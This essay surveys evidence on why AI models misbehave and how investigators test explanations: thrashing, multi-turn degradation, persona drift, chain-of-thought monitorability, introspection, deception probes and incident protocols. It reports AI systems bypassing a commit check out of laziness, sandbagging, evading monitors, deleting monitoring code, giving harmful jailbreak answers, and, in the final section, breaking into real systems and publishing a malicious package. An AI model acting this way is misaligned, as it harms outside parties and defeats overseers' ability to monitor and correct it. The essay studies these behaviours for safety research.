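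Features associated with panic and with admitting mistakes were active during many episodes of thrashing, and a frustration feature was active in some. In its later card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged activations over 40 episodes and found that directions for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" spiked when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled and returned to normal when it recovered. Directions for calm and contentment did the opposite. This timing suggests that the emotional states are a response to the error rather than its original cause, though they could still prolong the loop.

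Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's training, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for Opus 4.6. The panic feature was active in about 0.5% of Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning episodes, often with no expressed distress, so it is a poor sign of thrashing on its own. Mythos Preview also thrashed over variable names in code, so Anthropic widened its explanation from incorrect answer keys to memorised sequences in general. The model usually recovered, but occasionally gave up and returned something like an empty list. Anthropic did not see the behaviour in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and expects it to be rare outside training.

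When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6 about thrashing, one instance described its computation as "overridden by something external to its reasoning". That resembles compulsion, but whatever is outside the reasoning could still be part of the model. Training produced both the ability to calculate 24 and the habit of writing 48, and both are in the same weights. The mechanism seems more accurately described as a conflict between two trained tendencies than as an outside force.

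We can still call this compulsion if we have grounds for attributing the calculation, rather than the memorised answer, to the model itself. We have some grounds, because the same reasoning presumably solves many other geometry problems, whereas the memorised answer applies to only one. But Ayer's kleptomaniac would never stop halfway through a theft, and Mythos Preview usually recovers, so its impulse is weaker than a true compulsion. Researchers could test how narrow the impulse is by changing the numbers in the problem so that the correct answer is 30. If the model calculates 30 and writes 30, the habit depends on the exact problem, but if it still writes 48, the general wording is enough to trigger it.

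Harmful actions could arise in the same way. Suppose developers accidentally reward a destructive command in one kind of task. The model might later write that its operators would not want the command to run, and then run it. If the model really represented the command as unwanted, this would meet the definition of misalignment, but the cause would be a training error specific to that kind of task. The incident would not be good evidence that the model takes destructive actions in other tasks.

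### Getting lost in a conversation

Long sessions can impair a model even when the software works. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took tasks that fit in one message and revealed the details gradually. In one maths problem, the simulated user first asked how long a boy would need to get ready for a snowball fight, then explained in separate messages how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole task in one message.

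Splitting a task into pieces might lose information, so Laban and Hayashi also gave the models all the pieces in one message, as a list. Performance stayed at about 95% of its original level. Most of the drop in performance must therefore come from giving the pieces gradually over a conversation.

They ran each task ten times and measured a model's aptitude, which is its 90th-percentile score, and its unreliability, which is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. In gradual conversations, aptitude fell by only 16% on average, but unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but their performance varied much more between runs. This fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become less consistent as runs get longer.

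The models did worse partly because they answered before they had all the facts. They filled the gaps with assumptions, and later relied on those answers even when new messages contradicted them. Repeating all the user's messages at the end helped but did not solve the problem. On four of the tasks, it raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when the model received everything at the start.

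An evaluator can use the same comparison to investigate a harmful action. If an agent deletes the wrong files after twenty messages, the evaluator can combine the user's instructions into one fresh prompt and run the agent again. If the deletions stop, an early wrong assumption is a likely cause, and the action was probably a mistake. But a fresh prompt also removes everything else in the conversation, including any pressure from the user. For a more precise test, the evaluator can keep the conversation and remove only the answer in which the model made the assumption.

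These experiments measured performance on ordinary tasks, not harm. The newest models tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, date from 2025, so the effect may be smaller in current systems. The researchers suspect that it is larger in real conversations, because their simulated users always eventually supplied enough information.

### Drifting from the assistant persona

Lu and colleagues studied a different problem, in which the model stops behaving like the usual assistant. In Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) played up to 275 characters, such as a bard or a consultant. The researchers averaged each model's activations when it answered as itself and when it fully adopted another character, and took the difference:

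$$v = \mu_{\text{assistant}} - \mu_{\text{characters}}.$$

They call this direction the Assistant Axis. When the activations behind an answer are high on the axis, they resemble those of the default assistant, and when they are low, the model is closer to playing another character.

Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. All three models stayed close to the assistant when the user wanted help with code or writing. Although no user attempted a jailbreak, the models drifted away when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about whether AI systems are conscious.

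Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mainly on the user's latest message, rather than on the gradual wear that "drift" suggests, though each message also depends on the conversation so far. The content of the latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. A model can also return to the assistant persona. In one example, a jailbreak had turned Qwen into a broker of inside information. After a series of practical how-to questions, its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next unethical request in half of the runs.

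Leaving the assistant persona makes harm more likely but does not guarantee it. The researchers opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of character and question, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The first answer's distance from the assistant persona correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39–0.52, which corresponds to about 15–27% of the variation in that rate. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Answers close to the assistant persona were very rarely harmful.

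To keep models near the assistant, the researchers used activation capping. If $h$ is the activation at some layer, $v$ is scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed, they replace

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

With $\tau = 5$, an activation at position 3 moves up to 5, and one at position 7 stays where it is. The cap was applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

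That figure comes from jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona, not from ordinary long chats. Without capping, those jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time, so more than a quarter would still work with it. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same kind of jailbreak, so the result would probably be somewhat worse on new attacks.

The evidence on long chats comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. In another, Qwen told a user with increasingly delusional beliefs that they were not losing touch with reality. When the researchers resent the same user messages with capping switched on, the models recognised the distress or encouraged the users to seek other people's support. Using the same messages made this a fair test of the cap, although the later messages were replies to answers that the capped model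 never gave. The results are good evidence that these harmful answers depended on the model leaving its usual persona. They do not show how often real conversations go this way, and none of the models was a frontier system.

### Two public explanations

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that accidentally restored old instructions. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that one instruction described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The company said the update led Grok to draw on users' posts even when they were extremist. Wccftech quotes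 xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

Outsiders could check some of the timing. The update was live for 16 hours, so it ended at about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok began disowning its posts at around that time. But xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Outsiders could not tell from the timing whether the old instructions, the new ones or both caused the posts, and they could not inspect the faulty code.

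Musk gave a somewhat different explanation, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a propensity of the model. Grok's own output attributed the failure to "an earlier model iteration", which conflicts with xAI's claim that the model was not the cause. xAI's explanation also came from the @Grok account, although Maginative considered it an official company statement. A chatbot's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence, because the chatbot may have no information about which code was running.

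xAI may be right that only the instructions changed, but the same instructions might have had little effect on another model. Dubiński and colleagues' prompt about not worrying over the politically correct, for example, brought out misalignment only in the models with bad training data. Their questions were very different from arguments on X, so this is only a hint. A proper test would give the old and new instructions, with the same user posts, to Grok and to several other models. If they all praised Hitler under the old instructions, the instructions would explain almost everything. If only Grok did, its policy would be an important part of the cause.

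Anthropic's explanation of its serving bugs was more detailed, and customers could have tested part of it while the bugs were active. The two bugs Anthropic introduced in late August did not affect Claude on Amazon's and Google's platforms, so someone could have sent the same prompts to the same model through Anthropic and through Amazon and checked whether foreign characters appeared only in the answers from Anthropic. Anthropic also published code that it says reproduces the compiler fault, and its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), gives dated updates on the investigation.

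The scale of the problem was much harder to check. Willison (2025) quotes an early notice saying that the routing bug affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic later put the figure at 16% in the worst hour, and said that about 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. The two may be consistent, since the first covers a whole month, but only Anthropic had the logs needed to check. Outsiders also could not verify its assurance that it never reduces quality to cope with demand.

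### Faults that developers can foresee

xAI had also blamed altered instructions before the July posts. Czopek describes two incidents from earlier in 2025. In February, an employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in answers about baseball and other unrelated subjects, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change to the prompt.

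After three such incidents in six months, it is hard to treat altered instructions as something outside the system. A more general objection is that developers should not exclude degraded runs when they describe how their models behave. Users deal with a whole product, whose tools will sometimes fail and whose conversations will sometimes become long and emotional, so the average over ordinary use, $\bar H_{\text{use}}$, should include those runs.

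Leaving degraded conditions out of an evaluation can seriously distort the result. Suppose 2% of sessions are long and emotional and lead to harm 5% of the time, while the rest do so 0.01% of the time. The overall rate is about 0.11%, and roughly nine-tenths of the harmful sessions are long and emotional. An evaluator who tested only the other sessions would report a rate of 0.01%, about one-eleventh of the overall rate.

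The objection seems right about whether a product is safe to release, but a compiler bug and a drifting persona still need different fixes. Developers also cannot list every fault in advance. Few people, for example, would have predicted a bug that appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on.

Developers can cause the more predictable faults on purpose before release. They can disconnect a tool, restore an old system prompt or continue an emotional conversation for fifty turns, and measure how $H(x)$ changes. Testers who supply only working tools will not see whether a model reports a broken tool after ten attempts or tries 847 workarounds.

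## What the model says and what its internals show

The broken-tool explanation for Mythos Preview's 847 attempts is convincing partly because the model wrote about its failing commands as it worked. Investigators can also ask a model afterwards why it acted, or look for the reason in its activations. Each of these sources can be wrong, and all three can be wrong at once. The agent that deleted its monitoring code, for example, might have complained in its chain of thought that the code was slow. It might later say that it only wanted to speed up the program, and a lie detector trained on its activations might find nothing, even if this innocent explanation is false.

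### What the chain of thought leaves out

A model's written reasoning can omit something that affected its action. Researchers can check for this by planting a hint in a question that gives away an answer. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause. The text can also include reasons that made little or no difference. For example, in the *Thought Branches* experiments, removing sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether models chose blackmail. Groups led by Turpin and Lanham warned in 2023 that such text frequently misrepresents the underlying computation, as recounted in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026).

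The most recent evidence of omission concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has lower monitorability than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading its chain of thought. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. According to the system card, as quoted by the technology site The Stack, monitorability is lower "across most output token lengths", so shorter reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

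These results mostly concern what Astra can do when told to, not how likely it is to do it unprompted. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. If those flags depended on reading the chain of thought, however, Astra's lower monitorability could explain part of the improvement. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which would include deleting a file.

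Lower monitorability weakens the evidence from a clean chain of thought more than the evidence from an incriminating one. Suppose that 10% of suspicious deletions come from agents trying to escape oversight, and that these agents write about escape 80% of the time, while other agents do so 1% of the time. An investigator who reads about escape can be about 90% sure of the motive, and one who finds nothing can lower the probability to about 2%. If only 30% of the agents with the motive write about it, those probabilities become 77% and 7%. Incriminating text is still strong evidence, but the probability of the motive after a clean chain of thought has more than tripled.

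The reasoning of later models may be even harder to read. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would extend this technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though it did not necessarily make Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

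Although a chain of thought can be unreliable, it is often the best place to look for hypotheses, because it is specific to the run and tends to include details that an investigator can change. If an agent writes that nobody will check the logs, the investigator can add a reviewer and rerun the task. A wrong hypothesis wastes only some reruns. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that monitoring chains of thought helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, though a 2025 paper that Pachocki co-wrote called the method "fragile". Gupta and colleagues would treat even a modest claim, such as the claim that a model recognised it was being evaluated, as a hypothesis that needs independent evidence.

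### Lindsey's prefill experiment

Asking a model why it acted adds little to rereading the transcript unless the model can draw on information that the transcript does not contain. A model may notice that someone has jailbroken it just by reading its own strange answer, but a person could do the same. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, therefore sets stricter conditions for introspection. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the internal state it describes, and that influence must not pass through the model's own output. The model must also register the state internally before describing it, but the paper's experiments test this only indirectly.

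One of them asks whether a model can tell its own words from words that someone else put in its turn:

1. Lindsey shows a Claude model a sentence and asks for the word that comes to mind as it reads.
2. Before the model can answer, he fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply.
3. He asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually answers that it was an accident.
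4. He repeats the conversation, but this time adds a pattern that represents "bread" to the model's activations while it reads the sentence, before the word appears. The model now more often answers that it meant to say "bread".

Lindsey got the pattern by recording the model's activations when someone asked it about bread and subtracting its average activations for other words. He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, he injected the pattern for a different word. Injecting the matching pattern after the prefilled word instead of before it did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore seems to depend partly on its earlier activations, as if it were checking what it had been about to say.

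The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker in other Claude models. In Opus 4.1 it appeared only when Lindsey injected the pattern within a certain range of layers, and it peaked slightly past the middle of the network. In a different task, he told Opus 4.1 that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, the model succeeded in about 20% of trials, which meant reporting an injection before mentioning the concept and then naming the concept correctly. Without an injection, none of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 trials. When Lindsey left out the explanation and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

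The model's answer in the fourth step is also false, because Lindsey chose the word. The model gives a made-up reason why the word came to mind, sometimes confidently. A model's explanation of why it acted can therefore be wrong even when it draws on the model's earlier state.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injected-thought task with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of usable answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, but they named the right concept in at most 13.9% and 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" three times out of four. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Some of the detection may be a tendency to say yes, since with injections at one of the better settings, Qwen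 also said in 29% of answers that it felt as though it had hands. If the same holds for misbehaviour, a model's report that something went wrong deserves more trust than its explanation of what went wrong.

### Disowning harmful answers

Nguyen and colleagues asked Lindsey's question about harmful text. They started ten open models' answers to 1,085 harmful requests with a prefill, and then asked each model whether it had meant to say that. Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed 25.3% of the prefilled answers as intended, on average. The researchers measure recognition as

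$$\Delta = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{ordinary answer}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{prefilled answer}).$$

The best model, Qwen3-14B, claimed about 87% of its ordinary answers as its own and 12.7% of the prefilled ones, a gap of 74.1 points. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had almost no gap, or a negative one.

The gap is hard to interpret because, on these requests, the ordinary answers were typically refusals and the prefilled ones were harmful. A model that claimed every refusal and disowned every harmful answer would score perfectly without any access to its earlier states. Models seem to do something like this. When they disowned an answer, they mostly cited safety or their rules, and the gap fell to nearly zero when the researchers removed the refusal direction from six models' weights. Removing a random direction also reduced the gap in most cases, so refusal is probably not the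 only mechanism. But a model might also disown a harmful answer it wrote without interference, because the answer is harmful, so a denial is weak evidence of an attack.

The wording of the question also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, the three larger Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not someone had. Training the models to answer the first question correctly did not improve their answers about tampering, and it made most of them easier to attack with a prefill.

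*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used trivial preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters, to avoid harmful content. The researchers inserted text favouring the option the model usually rejects, then asked whether the model had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of these insertions, depending on their position, with no false alarms. Stronger prompting raised this to 95% for inserted reasoning. The model also often returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign. This happened in 28% of trials when the researchers had inserted a whole earlier reply.

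A model's behaviour can therefore respond to something it does not report when asked. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that models predict the next token more confidently after their own text than after another model's. Their explicit answers about prefills depend on a separate mechanism that becomes active only just before they give their judgement.

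On longer tasks, Wang and colleagues found that models' claims of authorship depended on irrelevant cues. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successes. Hidden formatting tags added by the testing software also changed the models' answers. When the researchers inserted misaligned actions into Opus 4.5's history, it disowned 88% of them. But they had no examples of misaligned actions that Opus 4.5 had actually taken, so they could not measure how often it would disown its own.

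### How misaligned models describe themselves

A model might also be able to describe its general tendencies. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this on three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They made the models broadly harmful by fine-tuning them on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to repair them with correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models rated themselves in several ways, such as by choosing between "harmless" and "harmful" or giving a number. The researchers also measured harmfulness directly by asking 320 provocative questions ten times each and scoring the worst answer to each question.

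| Stage of training | Measured harmfulness (0–1) | Self-rated harmfulness (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models scored near zero on both measures. The two scales come from different tests, so the direction of change is more informative than how closely the numbers match. Both measures fell after the repair, but in the trivia models the self-ratings fell much further. Measured harmfulness dropped from 0.80 to 0.18 in the full-size trivia model, but the two smaller ones still averaged about 0.55. A developer who relied on self-ratings would have thought those two were far safer than they were.

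It is unclear whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning may have taught them to play a villain, who both gives harmful answers and describes itself as harmful. A model could then rate itself as harmful as part of the role, without examining its internals. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the models may have learned the self-description in this way. They note that the ratings changed with independently measured behaviour and reversed after the repair, but a change of persona would also explain both findings.

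Researchers could learn more by testing a model whose harmful habit does not fit an obvious character, such as the one Dubiński and colleagues trained to put poison only in fish recipes. If that model could report, without seeing any examples, that its fish recipes were dangerous and its other recipes safe, a general villain persona would not explain the answer.

A model's self-report may reflect both introspection and persona. Macar, Yang and colleagues report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models detect injected thoughts best when they answer as the trained assistant, so the persona can affect even reports with a real internal basis. The distinction may not matter much for predicting harm, because a self-rating can be a useful warning whatever produces it. It matters more when an investigator wants to know why a model did something, since a persona can supply a reason that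 fits the character but had no effect on the action. Developers can also train a model not to disclose its behavior, as with the 56 test models in AuditBench.

### What probes detect

Reading activations avoids relying on the model's honesty. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that looks for one property. To build a deception probe, researchers collect honest and deceptive answers, record the activations $h_t$ at each token, and fit a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score

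$$s_t = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot h_t + b))}$$

is high on the deceptive answers and low on the honest ones. They then usually average the scores over an answer and flag it if the average passes a threshold.

Averaging token scores can hide a short lie. If 5 tokens in a 100-token answer score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the average is only 0.14. Using the highest score would catch the lie, but one misleading token could then make an honest answer look like a lie. Gupta and colleagues note that studies combine scores in different ways and often report only one.

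A more basic problem is that the deceptive examples may differ from the honest ones in ways unrelated to deception. Researchers commonly get deceptive answers by telling a model to lie or by giving it a character with a reason to lie, so the probe may learn to recognise false statements or role-play instead of deception. Gupta and colleagues tested two published probes for Llama 3.3 70B on text that had these features but was honest in context. In one set, the model played a game in which everyone knew that only wrong answers counted. In another, it read out an actor's line containing a lie.

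| Honest test | How often the probes flagged it as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, the wrong-answers game, counterfactuals and reciting a line | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% for one probe, 4% for the other |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie and translating a lie | Below 36% |

The probes evidently do not detect an intention to mislead. The framing of the task seems to matter a great deal, and not just the content of the lie, since translating a lie set the probes off much less often than reciting one. If a probe flagged 95% of lies and 87% of sarcastic remarks, a flag would be only about 1.1 times as likely for a lie as for sarcasm, and an investigator could hardly use it to tell the two apart.

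Gupta and colleagues warn that the results may not generalise to other probes or models. One of the probes was trained on unfinished statements, but they averaged its scores over whole answers, which might have made it less accurate. Still, a suspicious transcript from a safety test is likely to contain role-play, high stakes and talk of deception, the conditions where false alarms are most likely.

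Even an accurate probe may detect something that did not affect the action. In another experiment, Lindsey told Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Opus 4.1's activations represented aquariums strongly, but the representation faded by the last layer and the model could write the sentence without mentioning them. When Lindsey told it *not* to think about aquariums, the representation was weaker but still slightly above normal. An agent whose instructions forbid sabotage might represent sabotage throughout a harmless task.

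To show that a representation affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether behaviour changes, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal. If behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues point out that the direction that best predicts a behaviour is often not the one that best controls it, so a probe can detect a behaviour well even if steering along its direction has no effect.

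### Putting activations into words

A probe can find only the property that its builders chose. Researchers who do not know what to look for can ask a language model to describe activations in words. They run the model on the original transcript and copy its activations at a chosen token. They then write a second prompt that asks for a description or summary, with a placeholder for the thing to be described, and insert the copied activations there. The model completes the prompt as if the activations were the thing to be described. Lindsey describes versions of this method by Chen and colleagues and by Ghandeharioun and colleagues. The activation oracle that Anthropic used on the triangle problem is a related tool.

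Lindsey observes that these methods use a model's access to its own states without the model being aware that it is analysing itself. This may be an advantage, since the model has no obvious reason to defend its conduct when the prompt does not ask about it. But the model will produce a fluent description whether or not it can interpret the activations. It might fall back on a common guess, as Qwen did with "apple", or follow a suggestion in the prompt. For example, a question about what the agent was hiding assumes that it was hiding something. The description may also reflect only the topic of the transcript. If the agent has been reading a file about oversight, a readout that mentions oversight is little evidence of why the agent deleted the code.

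To check whether a readout is made up, investigators can insert activations from an unrelated transcript, or random ones, and ask the same question. If the readout still mentions escaping oversight, that answer is coming from the question rather than the activations. Agreement with another method helps more, as in the triangle case, where the oracle's phrase about the standard answer fitted what the attribution graph had shown.

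Agreement is weaker evidence when one source has influenced another. If the agent's chain of thought is still in its context when an investigator asks for its reasons, it can repeat what it wrote. A probe may also respond to words in the chain of thought rather than the motive behind them. Investigators can reduce this influence by removing the chain of thought before they ask, and by reading activations from before the model first mentions a motive.

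| Source | What it assumes | How it can fail | What would corroborate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model writes down what affects its action | It omits a cause or gives a reason that had no effect | Change the factor it mentions, or edit the reasoning, and rerun |
| Later self-report | The model can access its earlier state and describes it truthfully | It infers an answer from the transcript, plays a persona or follows the wording of the question | Ask in several ways, include text whose author is known, and compare with measured behaviour |
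| Probe | The training examples isolate the property, which looks the same in new settings | It reacts to framing or topic, or finds information that the model did not use | Test it on honest text with the same surface features, then alter the representation and watch the behaviour |
| Description of activations | The model doing the describing can interpret them | It invents something plausible, repeats the topic or follows the prompt | Insert unrelated activations as a control, compare with another method, then change the proposed cause |

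## Investigations of single incidents

After a real incident, investigators usually have a transcript but no independent record of the model's motive. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 ICML paper, sets out a protocol for such cases. Investigators first read the chain of thought to form hypotheses about why the model acted. They then test each hypothesis by editing the environment and running the model again, adding other methods where useful. Because they can't check their conclusion against a known answer, they look for agreement among independent experiments.

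Investigators start with the chain of thought because an experiment can only test an explanation that someone has already thought of. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after someone had planted defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real ones. The model had mistaken the planted text for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data, which it had been trained to ignore. Investigators who had only considered that the model was deceiving users to protect its maker would have missed this explanation.

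The post's other examples include Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes finished tasks by aggressive methods that its users would not have endorsed. Anthropic's investigation suggested that the model gave more weight to completing the task than to the risks. The post counts both explanations as benign, but Opus 4.5 misunderstood its situation, whereas Mythos Preview seems to have taken risks on the user's behalf. The post lists ten such cases to persuade readers that alarming behaviour often has an innocent cause, so the list can't show how often it does.

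Editing the environment can also mislead investigators if they change only one thing at a time. In an earlier post, Aditya and Gerson asked the open model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. In the company's files, the model found that the main client was using the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. It raised concerns in 65% of runs. When Aditya and Gerson removed the ethically troubling content, the rate fell to 35%. It fell to about 3% only when they removed several possible motives together.

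The model's stated reasons were a poor guide to what influenced it most. It cited many motives at once, and the ethical content had the largest effect even though ethics was not the reason it cited most often. A purely ethical motive doesn't explain all the results, because the model raised concerns far more often when the email was going to the company's board (88%) than when it was going to a regulator (23%).

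### The agent that avoided fixing errors

The protocol's clearest worked example concerns laziness in Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model. The researchers asked it to add an automatic check to a software library, create a small marker file and commit that file (save it to the project's official history). The library already contained many errors of the kind the check looks for, so the check blocked the commit. The model could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that it bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

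In its chain of thought, the model often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. If that was the real reason, it should have used workarounds less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate fell smoothly as the researchers removed errors. The researchers also considered whether the model mistakenly thought it was not supposed to fix the errors. In that case, it should sometimes have advised against fixing them when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did.

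Together, these two findings are good evidence of laziness rather than a misunderstanding of the task. The falling rate alone could also mean that the model doubted it could fix so many errors, but the remarks about effort make that less likely.

The researchers then tested whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A narrow option would hide the workaround and a broad one would reveal it. A model trying to hide its conduct should choose the narrow option more often after a workaround than after fixing the errors properly. The researchers never saw this pattern, and concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

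Their evidence against misalignment is weak, as they acknowledge. The model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the two options, or known its work was wrong but been unwilling to cover it up. The low workaround rate also limits what the test can detect. Suppose a model that knew it was cheating tried to hide the fact one time in ten. In 100 runs, it would use a workaround about 13 times and have a 25% chance ($0.9^{13}$) of hiding none of them.

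The test also doesn't fully match the definition of misalignment, because an agent can knowingly act against its principals' intent without hiding it, just as an employee can openly ignore a rule. A cover-up would be strong evidence that the model knew its conduct was unwelcome, but if an agent doesn't expect to get into trouble, the absence of a cover-up is little evidence either way.

### Four break-ins during security tests

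The most detailed public investigation of real incidents is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems during capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, a model must break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of secret data called the flag. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies Irregular as the company that ran the exercises with Anthropic.

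According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. No prompt listed the systems that the models were allowed to attack. As is standard in such tests, the models also ran without the filters that normally block hacking requests.

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It said then that they were closer to operational failures, and that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic's evidence was that the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets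 evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The company found the fourth incident, which dates from January 2026, while preparing transcripts for outside investigators in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic is most concerned about the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to hack a fictional company. It soon reached the real internet, where it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, for the practice target to install. Getting a PyPI account took most of the run. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that examine new packages in isolation. One machine leaked its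 credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.

For the first piece of evidence, the investigators showed each tool output from the run, without its context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of a simulation for 72% of actions and did not address whether the output was real for 27%.

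The comparison is not quite fair to the model. The investigators asked the copies directly whether the outputs were real, whereas the model in the run had to raise the question itself. It also had a legitimate reason to expect a simulation, because its prompt said there was no internet access. If the prompt made it 99.9% sure at the start, or odds of about 1,000 to 1, and each realistic output was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one, ten independent outputs would bring the odds to about even. The outputs were not independent, since one elaborate simulation could explain many of them. But the run lasted almost 1,900 actions, and the model never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

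The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers shortly after settling on its plan, but in only roughly 15% by action 250, although evidence that the internet was real had kept accumulating. The figure jumped from near zero to about 40% after the software compacted the context, replacing earlier material to save space. The model's confidence apparently depended on the text it had built up in its context.

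For a second piece of evidence, the investigators replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding cues that the target was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment set up for the exercise, stayed at about 45%. If the model had been willing to attack only because it believed nothing was real, these doubts should have made it more cautious.

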